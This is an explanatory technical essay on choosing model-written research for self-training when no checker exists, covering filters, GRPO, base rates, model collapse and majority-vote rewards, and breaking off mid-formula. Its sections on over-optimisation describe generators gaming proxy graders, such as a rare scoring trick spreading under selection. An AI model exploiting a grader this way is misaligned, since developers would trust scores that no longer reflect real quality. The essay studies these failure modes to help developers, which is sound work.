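# Choosing model-generated research to train on when its correctness cannot be checked

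## What is being filtered, and why is there no answer key?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models first on text written by people and then, increasingly, on text written by models. In self-training, a model learns from outputs that it or a close copy of it generated. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which training on model-written data degraded the model. Developers therefore use a filter, a rule that determines which outputs enter training or how much each one counts.

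Filtering is easiest in mathematics with known answers and in code with tests, where a program called a ground-truth checker can mark the output. The checker takes very little compute and returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it is hard to game as long as passing the check is the real goal. Research mostly lacks such a checker, because there are no correct answers to compare a model's idea, plan or paper against. Developers instead use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the checker. The proxies in use are a model's agreement with itself, running the code or formally proving the claim, marks against a written rubric, survival under criticism, usefulness to later work, and citations.

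### The loop, with a checker in place

The generator, which is the model to be improved, writes many different outputs for a prompt. The checker or proxy scores each one. The filter keeps the high-scoring outputs, or gives them more weight, and the developer trains the generator on the filtered set. The improved generator then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran this loop with a checker on Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers and 2,342 introductory programming problems with test cases. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers discarded the wrong solutions and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems, which yield many correct solutions, would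 not crowd out hard ones. They restarted each round of training from the original model, which improved performance on related tasks more than continuing from the previous round's model did.

Training on these filtered solutions beat training on human-written ones, by a wide margin for the largest model. That comparison was a little unfair, since the model supplied several solutions per problem and the human data usually had one. So Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once and gave each training run exactly one solution per question. Training on the model's solutions still worked better. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns more easily from text close to what it already tends to write.

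Further rounds helped less reliably. In mathematics, the model scored 41% on the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. In programming, a second round made the test results worse while performance on the training problems kept rising, probably because the model was overfitting to a small problem set. A checker of final answers also accepts solutions that have the right answer but wrong reasoning. The model produced many more of these when Singh and colleagues, in preliminary experiments, showed it the correct answer to a hard problem and asked for a solution.

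### Hard and soft selection

ReST-EM keeps a sample or drops it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model adjusts itself to earn a higher score, looks like a different kind of procedure, but Song and colleagues write both as one reweighting:

$$f_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\cdot w(\hat u(x,y))$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator writes output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\hat u$ is the score, and $w$ turns the score into a weight. Keeping only samples that score at least $\tau$ gives those samples a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives $w = \exp(\hat u/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two outputs score 1 and 0, the first gets about seven times the weight of the second at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$, which is nearly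 the same as discarding the second.

The reinforcement learning method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a cornerstone for scaling reasoning in language models. The generator writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a score $r_i$, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

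$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its scores. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Older methods needed a second model to estimate the expected score, and using the group average instead saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

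The negative advantages take GRPO beyond soft selection, because the model also learns from its failures. Whether that matters much is in dispute. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on the successes came close to GRPO, and that most of GRPO's lead came from dropping prompts on which every attempt failed. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, gave both methods the same prompts and the same checker on a synthetic counting task. GRPO reached 77.8%, while training on kept samples reached 66.9%, no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. Restricting the training to prompts that the model sometimes solved did not help. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the methods drew their samples differently. Chaudhry's main comparison drew all the kept samples once, from the untrained model, whereas Xiong and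 colleagues drew new samples from the model as it trained. When Chaudhry drew new samples over three rounds, this recovered about 30% of the gap. *DeepSeekMath* had also found that fresh samples beat a single early draw, and that GRPO beat both. Chaudhry tested only one small model on one type of problem, so the results are limited evidence about what happens at larger scale.

Two side results of that experiment bear on research. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model already solved 98% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved no more than that. Selection had made occasional successes reliable. A filter for research would likewise need good papers to turn up now and then among the samples before it could promote them. Chaudhry also trained one model with a reward for any clearly stated final answer, correct or not. Accuracy on randomly sampled attempts rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, although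 accuracy on the model's single most likely answer fell. This was a single run, but it is a problem for anyone who filters by proxy, because a score that did not measure correctness still produced apparent progress.

### Taking a paper apart

A model might write a machine-learning paper arguing that garbled documents in the training text slow down the training of small language models. The proposed remedy is to split each batch of text in half, compare the directions in which the two halves would move the model, and take a smaller step when they disagree. The paper reports that models trained this way reach the same quality in 15% fewer steps. It attributes the saving to the reduced influence of garbled documents and predicts that the method will change how laboratories train their largest systems.

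A filter that gives this paper one score is scoring six different things. The compute estimates below assume that one training run occupies an eight-processor machine for a day, and the reading times are guesses.

| Part | What one could check today | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea: smaller steps when the halves disagree | Whether somebody has published it before; its promise shows only in the trying | A literature search | Hours for novelty, the length of the project for promise |
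| Plan | Whether it has a fair baseline, repeated runs and separate test data | Perhaps an hour of an expert's time | Days |
| Code | Whether it runs and passes tests; whether it does what the text describes | Minutes of computing, an hour or more of reading | The same day |
| Measured result: 15% fewer steps | Whether new runs give the same figure (two methods, five runs each) | 80 processor-days | Ten days on one machine |
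| Causal claim: garbled text explains the saving | Whether the saving vanishes on clean text and grows with added garbage, and whether smaller steps alone do as well (three methods, four levels of garbage, five runs each) | 480 processor-days | Two months on one machine |
| Claim of importance | What experts expect now; what laboratories adopt later | Hours of expert opinion | Years for adoption |

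Code comes closest to having an answer key, but its tests cover only part of the question. A program can run without error and still implement a different method from the one the text describes. Checking the causal claim takes six times as much work as checking the measurement it explains, because a fair test has to rule out the possibility that smaller steps help regardless of why they are taken.

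These delays add up during training because GRPO needs a score for every output before it can take its next step. Chaudhry's small experiment ran for 300 steps and scored 19,200 outputs. If each score took ten days, those 300 steps would take more than eight years, even with enough machines to score all of a step's outputs at once.

### Three reasons for the missing key

Researchers commonly sort tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Much of the imaginary paper fits neither description. Its claim that the method saves 15% of the steps is objectively true or false, but no checker can confirm it in the time a training step allows.

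*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides tasks more finely, into three classes. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic or a formal proof, the question determines the answer. In an ideally verifiable task, more information would determine it, as when a doctor unsure of a diagnosis can order another test. In an unverifiable task, no amount of information would determine the answer, because the right answer depends on taste or standpoint. Majumdar measures the shortfall from perfect reliability as $1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$, where $\delta_r$ is the part that further information could remove and $\delta_u$ is the part that nothing can remove. For research, the ideally verifiable class needs to be divided again, according to whether the missing information can be bought now or cannot yet be obtained by anyone.

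**Checking takes too much time or money.** This is the problem with the measured result and, for the most part, with the causal claim and the plan, whose answers could be found with enough of both. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They describe running the planned experiments as slow and expensive. They used human judgement only for the final evaluation, where their study with machine-learning experts took 225 hours. If a generator wrote eight plans for each of the 6,872 research goals in their machine-learning training set, and an expert spent half an hour on each plan, a single pass would take about 27,000 hours. In medicine, trying out a half-trained model's flawed plans would raise ethical concerns as well as waste resources.

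**The truth is unknown.** Whether the 15% saving would hold in a model far larger than any that exists is a question of fact, but no one can answer it today, whatever their budget. The same goes for whether an untried idea is promising or an open mathematical conjecture is true.

**Some qualities are a matter of judgement.** Competent people with all the facts can disagree about whether a paper is important or its question is interesting, and averaging their opinions does not produce a correct answer. Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers, who write their aims and constraints into the goal before the model begins to plan.

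These reasons call for different remedies, so it is unhelpful to lump them together as "unverifiable". If full checks are too expensive, a developer can pay for them on a small random sample and estimate how often the proxy is wrong. If the truth is not yet known, the developer can only wait, or test the proxy on settled questions and hope that it behaves the same way on open ones. If the quality is a matter of judgement, a proxy can at most agree with a chosen group of people, whose judgement then becomes the standard. More than one reason can apply to the same part of a paper. The importance of the imaginary method, for example, depends partly on how many laboratories will adopt it and partly on what one thinks is worth having.

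### Why a substitute might work at all

A model might be able to identify correct papers even when they are too expensive to check, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, filling in a sudoku takes effort, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. The generator-verifier gap is the degree to which a model judges outputs better than it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts the gap as positive when a model is right more often by choosing among several candidate answers than by writing a single one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned to accurately distinguish valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once, from invalid ones, though it could not produce a single valid route. However, it learned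 this from labelled examples, and research has few of them.

Song and colleagues define the gap as the average true quality of the generator's outputs after reweighting, minus the average before. For a single prompt, a line of algebra turns that into

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}_f(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}_f[w]}$$

where $u$ is the true quality and the subscript $f$ means that covariance and average run over what the generator in fact writes. A proxy can therefore be wrong about a great many papers and still help, provided that it tends to give the better ones more weight. But the covariance belongs to a particular generator. Once training has changed what the generator writes, the same proxy may track quality less well, or track it backwards.

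The gap is far from universal. Song and colleagues had models score their own answers and measured how much filtering by those scores would help. On trivia questions the gain stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is easy in principle, three of the four Qwen-2 models gained nothing, while the largest went from 9% correct to about 26%. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, since stronger generators make subtler mistakes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely score differently, but the contrast between trivia and sudoku should remain. Spotting that a plan has no baseline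 is similar to checking a sudoku, whereas deciding from the text alone whether garbled documents really explain a 15% saving seems closer to judging a trivia answer.

A developer can also create a gap between judge and writer by giving the judge information the writer lacks. Goel and colleagues graded the plans with a frozen copy of the original model, so the grader was no more capable than the generator at the start. But the grader could see a list of requirements drawn from the published paper behind each research goal, and the generator could not. Running the code similarly gives the judge a result that was not in the text. This approach does not assume that judging is easier than writing, but it needs a source for the extra information, and a new research question has no finished paper to provide it.

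## How accurate does an imperfect filter have to be?

Any proxy will accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. How many such mistakes a developer can tolerate depends on how often the generator is wrong. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 papers, of which 800 are wrong, and a filter accepts 90% of the correct papers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 180 correct papers and 240 wrong ones. Most of the training set is wrong, even though the filter is three times as likely to accept a correct paper as a wrong one.

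### Base rates

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $\phi$ the rate at which the filter accepts good outputs, and $\psi$ the rate at which it accepts bad ones (the false acceptance rate). The precision of the kept set, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are good, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,\phi}{(1-p)\,\phi + p\,\psi}$$

Dividing the good outputs kept by the bad ones kept separates the generator's contribution from the filter's:

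$$\frac{\text{good kept}}{\text{bad kept}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\phi}{\psi}$$

At $p = 0.8$ the generator produces one good paper for every four bad ones. A filter that keeps 90% of the good papers ($\phi = 0.9$) and 30% of the bad ones ($\psi = 0.3$) triples those odds to 3:4, a precision of 0.43. If $\psi$ is lowered to 0.2, the filter multiplies the original odds by 4.5, to 9:8, a precision of 0.53.

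The filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the precision of what it keeps. With $\psi = 0.3$ the filter classifies 74% of the papers correctly, while a filter that rejected everything would classify 80% correctly and keep nothing. The ratio $\phi/\psi$ matters more. A stricter filter that accepts only 30% of good papers and 5% of bad ones keeps 60 good and 40 bad, a precision of 0.6, but it rejects 140 good papers. A developer who can easily generate more papers may well accept that loss.

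The following table gives the highest false acceptance rate that still reaches a given precision, for a filter that accepts 90% of good outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Limit on ψ for 50% precision | Limit on ψ for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Ambitious research probably belongs in the lower rows, because most attempts at a hard question fail. The base rate can also fall as training goes on, so a filter that is accurate enough at first can become inadequate without changing. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a system that generates candidate discoveries, filters them and retrains on what it keeps. A correct result counts as a discovery only once, so new discoveries become rarer as the system uses up the easy ones. Suppose that 20% of outputs are new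 and correct at first, but that later only 2% are, with 18% repeating known results and 80% wrong throughout. If the filter accepts 90% of correct outputs, it must keep $\psi$ below 22.5% at the start and below 2.25% later for new discoveries to outnumber errors.

### The breakdown point

There is a theoretical reason to care about a precision of one half. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple learning problem in which every example has one of two labels. A generator labels the examples and gets a share $p$ of them wrong, a filter keeps some of them, and a new model learns to classify from the kept examples. The theorem concerns the breakdown point

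$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

The new model agrees with the best possible classifier on 100% of test examples if $p$ is below $p^*$, and on 0% if $p$ is above $p^*$, because it has then learned the opposite of the right labels.

The condition $p < p^*$ rearranges to $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$, which means that the filter keeps more good examples than bad ones. The theorem therefore requires precision above one half. In the running example, $\psi = 0.3$ gives a breakdown point of $p^* = 0.75$, so the generator's error rate of 0.8 is too high. With $\psi = 0.2$, the breakdown point rises to 0.82 and training succeeds. The breakdown point is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a perfect filter.

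The sharp switch from completely wrong to completely right as precision rises from 0.43 to 0.53 depends on the theorem's assumptions. With only two labels, all mistakes on a given example are the same mistake, so they push the new model in the same direction. With unlimited data, random variation averages out, and the majority label determines what the model learns. The theorem also assumes that the filter treats each example independently, with the same acceptance rates throughout.

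Research errors break all of these assumptions. A paper can be wrong in thousands of ways. If 43% of the kept papers are sound and the others fail for unrelated reasons, the sound approach may still be the most common pattern in the data, and the theorem is too pessimistic. If most of the bad papers make the same mistake, such as inferring a cause from one measurement, their errors reinforce each other much as in the two-label case. Data are also limited, though more data would not always help. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a mediocre filter gave its best results with about 10,000 selected examples, and training on more of them made the model worse. Finally, the filter's errors are not independent when many papers share a flaw it misses, because it then lets all of them through.

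### Learning from a mostly wrong set

The new model in the theorem must give each example a single label, but a generator samples its outputs. A generator trained on a set that is 43% good would ideally write good papers about 43% of the time, up from 20%. If the developer repeated the process, each round would triple the odds of a good paper again, giving 69% after the second round and 87% after the third. This assumes that the model imitates its training set exactly and that the filter's acceptance rates never change. Under those conditions, any filter that accepts good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones will eventually lead to a model that writes almost only good papers.

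Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same threshold for GRPO. They define $J = \phi - \psi$ and show that, in an idealised model with a learning rate $\eta$, the share of bad outputs changes over training time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. When $J$ is positive, bad outputs die out. When $J$ is zero nothing systematic happens, and when it is negative bad outputs take over. Noise in the filter then affects how quickly the model improves and has no effect on where it ends up. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on Python problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

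In this model, false rejections also make the last errors take much longer to remove. The share of bad outputs eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the filter never rejects a good output, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

For training a generator, Rad and colleagues' threshold seems more relevant than the breakdown point. But a filter that beats chance on average may still not be good enough, because it can miss most papers with a particular flaw. Suppose that out of every 100 papers, 20 are good, 70 have ordinary flaws, and 10 make an unsupported causal claim that nobody can refute from the text alone. The filter accepts 90% of the good papers, 10% of those with ordinary flaws, and 90% of those with the unsupported claim. Its average false acceptance rate is 20%, and after one round 53% of the papers it keeps are good, the same as in the earlier example.

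In later rounds, the share of good papers would rise to 84% and then 96% if the filter's mistakes fell at random. Here it rises to 65% and then stalls at 67%, because good papers and papers with the unsupported claim pass equally often and so keep their original ratio of two to one. If the filter accepted papers with the unsupported claim slightly more often than good papers, they would eventually replace the good papers. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance rates may drift during training, in which case the equation describes only the direction of learning at a given moment.

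Evidence from filters with natural flaws points to an outcome between these extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow in any of the three model families, which agrees with the theory, but it fell in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. They leave open whether the errors are permanent or just slow to disappear.

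### A stronger model is not always a better selector

Feng and colleagues also measured how much a good selector could add. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compute the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which are five numbers that characterise it. They counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%. The model's single best guess was correct 20.2% of the time. They then used beam search, which follows several promising answers at once, to collect 50 candidates per matrix. Using the true eigenvalues to pick the best candidate raised accuracy to 60.4%. Picking the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 19.2%, slightly below the accuracy of the single guess and about a third of the accuracy with perfect selection.

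The researchers trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. They kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones, chosen at random. Without filtering, even 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, produced a model worse than the generator. Perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy. With 10 million answers, the new model outperformed the generator once $p^*$ reached about 0.65, at which point the filter let through roughly 54% of the wrong answers.

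Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate and take this as support for the theorem. This seems to conflict with the beam-search test, in which the generator was wrong about 80% of the time at the same tolerance. If the 80% figure also applies here, the new model overtook the generator when only about a third of its training answers were correct. That would fit better with the idea that a generator can learn from a mostly wrong set than with a strict requirement that precision exceed one half.

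The last experiment used news summaries, which are closer to research in that no summary is simply right. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. It then wrote summaries for the whole collection, and three different selectors chose which ones to keep:

- An oracle, which measured word overlap with the professional summaries, did best. Training on its top eighth even beat training on all the professional summaries.
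- Llama-2 itself, keeping the summaries it found most probable, produced a model better than the original generator.
- Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries than Llama-2, did no better than random selection.

It seems odd that Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at selecting them. Feng and colleagues point out that a filter's value depends on how its mistakes relate to the generator's, and that Llama-3's judgements were a poor guide to the quality of Llama-2's summaries. Self-selection also helped for reasons unrelated to judgement, because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from and drew on articles that the generator had not trained on. It would therefore be rash to conclude that models generally judge their own work well, especially since the models tested are now old.

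However, the breakdown point did predict which selector would work best, and a developer can estimate it before training. To do so, the developer counts how many good and bad outputs the filter accepts in a reliably labeled sample from the same generator. The grader's published accuracy can't replace this test, because it was measured on other outputs. The lower rows of the table above also require a large sample. If a filter rejects all 100 bad papers in a test, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that $\psi$ is below about 3%.

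### What happens over many rounds

The decline that Feng and colleagues saw without filtering is a case of model collapse, in which a model deteriorates because it trains on model-written data, though researchers have not settled on a formal definition. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on unfiltered outputs drifted away from the original data and lost variety. Each new model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's outputs, so it picks up some random error. These errors build up from round to round because nothing corrects them. Keeping the earlier data in the training set or adding real data slows or prevents the decline.

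A filter adds a pull of its own. Yi and colleagues analysed this for linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a set of numbers $\theta^*$ that relates inputs $x$ to noisy answers $y$. The generator makes a first estimate from a little real data and then uses it to write artificial examples. The filter has a different estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example when

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

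The left side measures how far the answer is from what $\theta_c$ predicts. On the right, $r$ sets how strict the filter is and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The filter accepts any answer that roughly agrees with its own estimate, $\theta_c$. Its bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the truth.

One round of training on accepted examples changes the generator's error in three ways. Generating the examples adds random error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Filtering out examples far from $\theta_c$ removes some of the random error caused by the generator's small real dataset. Filtering also adds bias by shifting the estimate towards $\theta_c$. The round helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the new bias, which is most likely when the generator started with little real data and so has a lot of random error to remove.

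Over many rounds, the filter's bias becomes the main source of error. Yi and colleagues prove that, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round, the generator's estimate converges to the filter's estimate, $\theta_c$, whatever the true value is. Suppose the true value of some effect is 10, the filter's estimate is 11 and the generator starts at 8. If each round halves the distance to the filter's estimate, the generator moves to 9.5, then 10.25, then 10.63, and ends up at 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 to 0.25, and then rises towards 1. A stricter filter would only bring the generator to 11 in fewer rounds.

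The final error of 1 is still lower than the initial error of 2, so whether the process is worthwhile depends on how biased the filter is compared with how wrong the generator was at the start. The error was lowest after the second round, but a developer who cannot check correctness has no obvious way to know when to stop.

Yi and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own best outputs, chosen by a second network that acted as the filter. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Filters trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator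 worse. The gains came from information the filter had and the generator lacked, which fits the theory and shows its limits. A similar test on news summaries produced steady early gains that later levelled off, but its filter compared each summary with one written by a person, so the test provides little evidence about biased proxies.

In research, the filter's estimate would be something like a grader's expectations about how the world works. If a grader tends to be biased towards the view that garbled training text causes most problems in small models, it would accept more papers that blame garbled text. The generator would then write more of them, and after enough rounds the papers would mostly confirm the grader's initial bias. A stricter threshold would only make this happen sooner. Yi and colleagues get a less optimistic result than Rad and colleagues because their filter's mistakes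 always favour answers near its own estimate.

### How selection removes variety

Even a filter with good taste can damage a generator by making its outputs too alike. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled what happens when people repeatedly pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model trains on the picks. If $r(x)$ is the appeal of output $x$ and people choose among many candidates, each round changes the generator's probabilities to

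$$p_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

After $t$ rounds, an output's weight has grown by a factor of $e^{t\,r(x)}$. This is the soft selection rule from reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds have the same effect as a single, stricter round at $\beta = 0.1$.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round of selection raises the average appeal of the outputs by at least an amount proportional to how much their appeal varies. Selection removes this variation as it proceeds, and the process stops only when all the remaining outputs score equally well. At that point the generator produces only outputs with the highest score it could reach at the start.

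They demonstrated this on a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Each round, the generator made 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up drawing only aeroplanes. In another test, the score was an image classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose. Classifiers are more confident about some categories than others, so the mix became steadily more lopsided even though the score wasn't designed to favour any category. A research filter could unintentionally do the same. If a grader is more confident about short experiments on small models, for example, these could crowd out everything else.

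Such narrowing can occur even when the filter treats all good outputs alike. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO gradually shifts all the probability onto the kind of correct output that was most common at the start. Training on majority votes can also lead to collapse, as the next section describes.

The usual remedy is to keep part of the training tied to something that selection does not change. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of the training mix real photographs, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the score still rose before levelling off. Avestimehr and colleagues analysed a related method, which penalises the generator for moving away from a fixed starting distribution. Without the penalty, an output that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of $e$ in relative probability every round, without limit. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a learning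 strength of $\eta$, the total advantage cannot exceed a factor of $e^{\eta/\lambda}$. For $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, that limit is about 7, compared with an advantage of about 22,000 after ten rounds without the penalty. However, the penalty also limits how far the generator can move towards outputs that really are better.

All of this assumes that the preferences behind the filter stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change as people see more of the model's outputs. It identifies this drift as a further risk and again finds that reference data have a stabilising effect. Reviewers who mostly read model-written papers might come to see that style as normal and so become a weaker check on the model.

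### Keeping only the highest scores

Graders often give scores instead of a yes or no, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring papers. Suppose that each paper's score is its true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. If the developer keeps the top 1%, those papers have an average score of 3.77 but an average quality of 1.88, both measured in standard deviations of quality above the mean, so half of their apparent advantage is luck. A perfect grader would have found papers with an average quality of 2.67.

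The general rule appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With averages set to zero, the expected quality of a paper with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With equal variances, the average quality of the selected papers is half their average score. Under this kind of noise, the selected papers are worse on average than their scores suggest, but stricter selection never lowers their average quality. Keeping only the top 0.01% would raise the average score to 5.60 and the average quality to 2.80, which is still half.

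In practice, stricter selection often backfires. Gao and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that they could use as often as they liked, so they replaced human judges with a large grader of six billion parameters. They trained smaller graders to imitate it, then either selected outputs that scored well on these proxies or trained a generator to produce them. The proxy score kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. Training past that peak is called over-optimisation.

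For selection of the best of $n$ outputs, true quality closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's original distribution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so selection could go further before quality fell. The models were small by today's standards, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

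The simple random noise described above cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that hard selection finds outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A small change to the earlier calculation shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose one paper in a thousand uses a trick that earns it a higher score than any honest paper, and these papers have an average quality of −3. The other papers have the same noisy scores as before.

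| Share of papers kept | Share of kept papers that use the trick | Average quality of kept papers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −3 |

The trick is so rare among all the papers that it barely lowers the proxy's measured accuracy. A developer who tested the grader on a few hundred randomly chosen papers would probably never see an example. Selection makes the trick more common among the chosen papers, and training on them then teaches the generator to use it more often. Over-optimisation also occurs in training on research plans (see the section on rubrics and model graders).

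Better proxies allow harder selection, but they need a lot of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied graders that learn from comparisons, each of which records which of two outputs is better. They show that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. For picking the best of $N$ outputs, $K$ is approximately $\log N - 1$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, selecting from still more candidates brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

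Aouad and colleagues used a grader with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. By the formula, that 500-fold increase raises the ceiling on quality by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, but a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. On either curve, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. Their grader could generate comparisons automatically, but comparisons of research would have to come from experts. At half an hour each, 600 comparisons would take 300 hours and 300,000 would take 150,000 hours.

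## Can a model's agreement with itself replace a checker?

The proxy that takes the fewest resources needs only the model and computing time. A developer can have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct, or can measure how confidently the model predicts its own text and reward confidence. Both methods rely on the fact that a model that partly understands a problem tends to be right more often when its answers are consistent and confident.

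### Voting on the answer

To turn a vote into a reward, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Training then proceeds as it would with a ground-truth checker.

The vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from each other. In the table below, a model gets three of eight attempts right on each of two problems.

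| Problem | Correct answer | The eight attempts | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 37 × 48? | 1,776 | 1,776 three times; 1,676, 1,736, 1,766, 1,786 and 1,876 once each | 1,776, which is right |
| How many whole numbers are there from 17 to 63, counting both ends? | 47 | 47 three times; 46 four times; 45 once | 46, which is wrong |

Under GRPO, each correct solution to the multiplication problem gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, the same as if a checker had marked them. On the counting problem, the four solutions that left out one end get an advantage of 1 and the three correct ones get −1, so training makes the model repeat that mistake more often. In the previous section's terms, the vote is a perfect filter for the multiplication problem ($\phi = 1$, $\psi = 0$), but for the counting problem it rejects every correct solution and accepts four of the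 five wrong ones ($\phi = 0$, $\psi = 0.8$).

Taking more votes makes the majority more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote will be wrong about 98% of the time.

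He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated voting leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally requires a checker.) If the majority answer has probability $p$, training fully on one round of votes would change it to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

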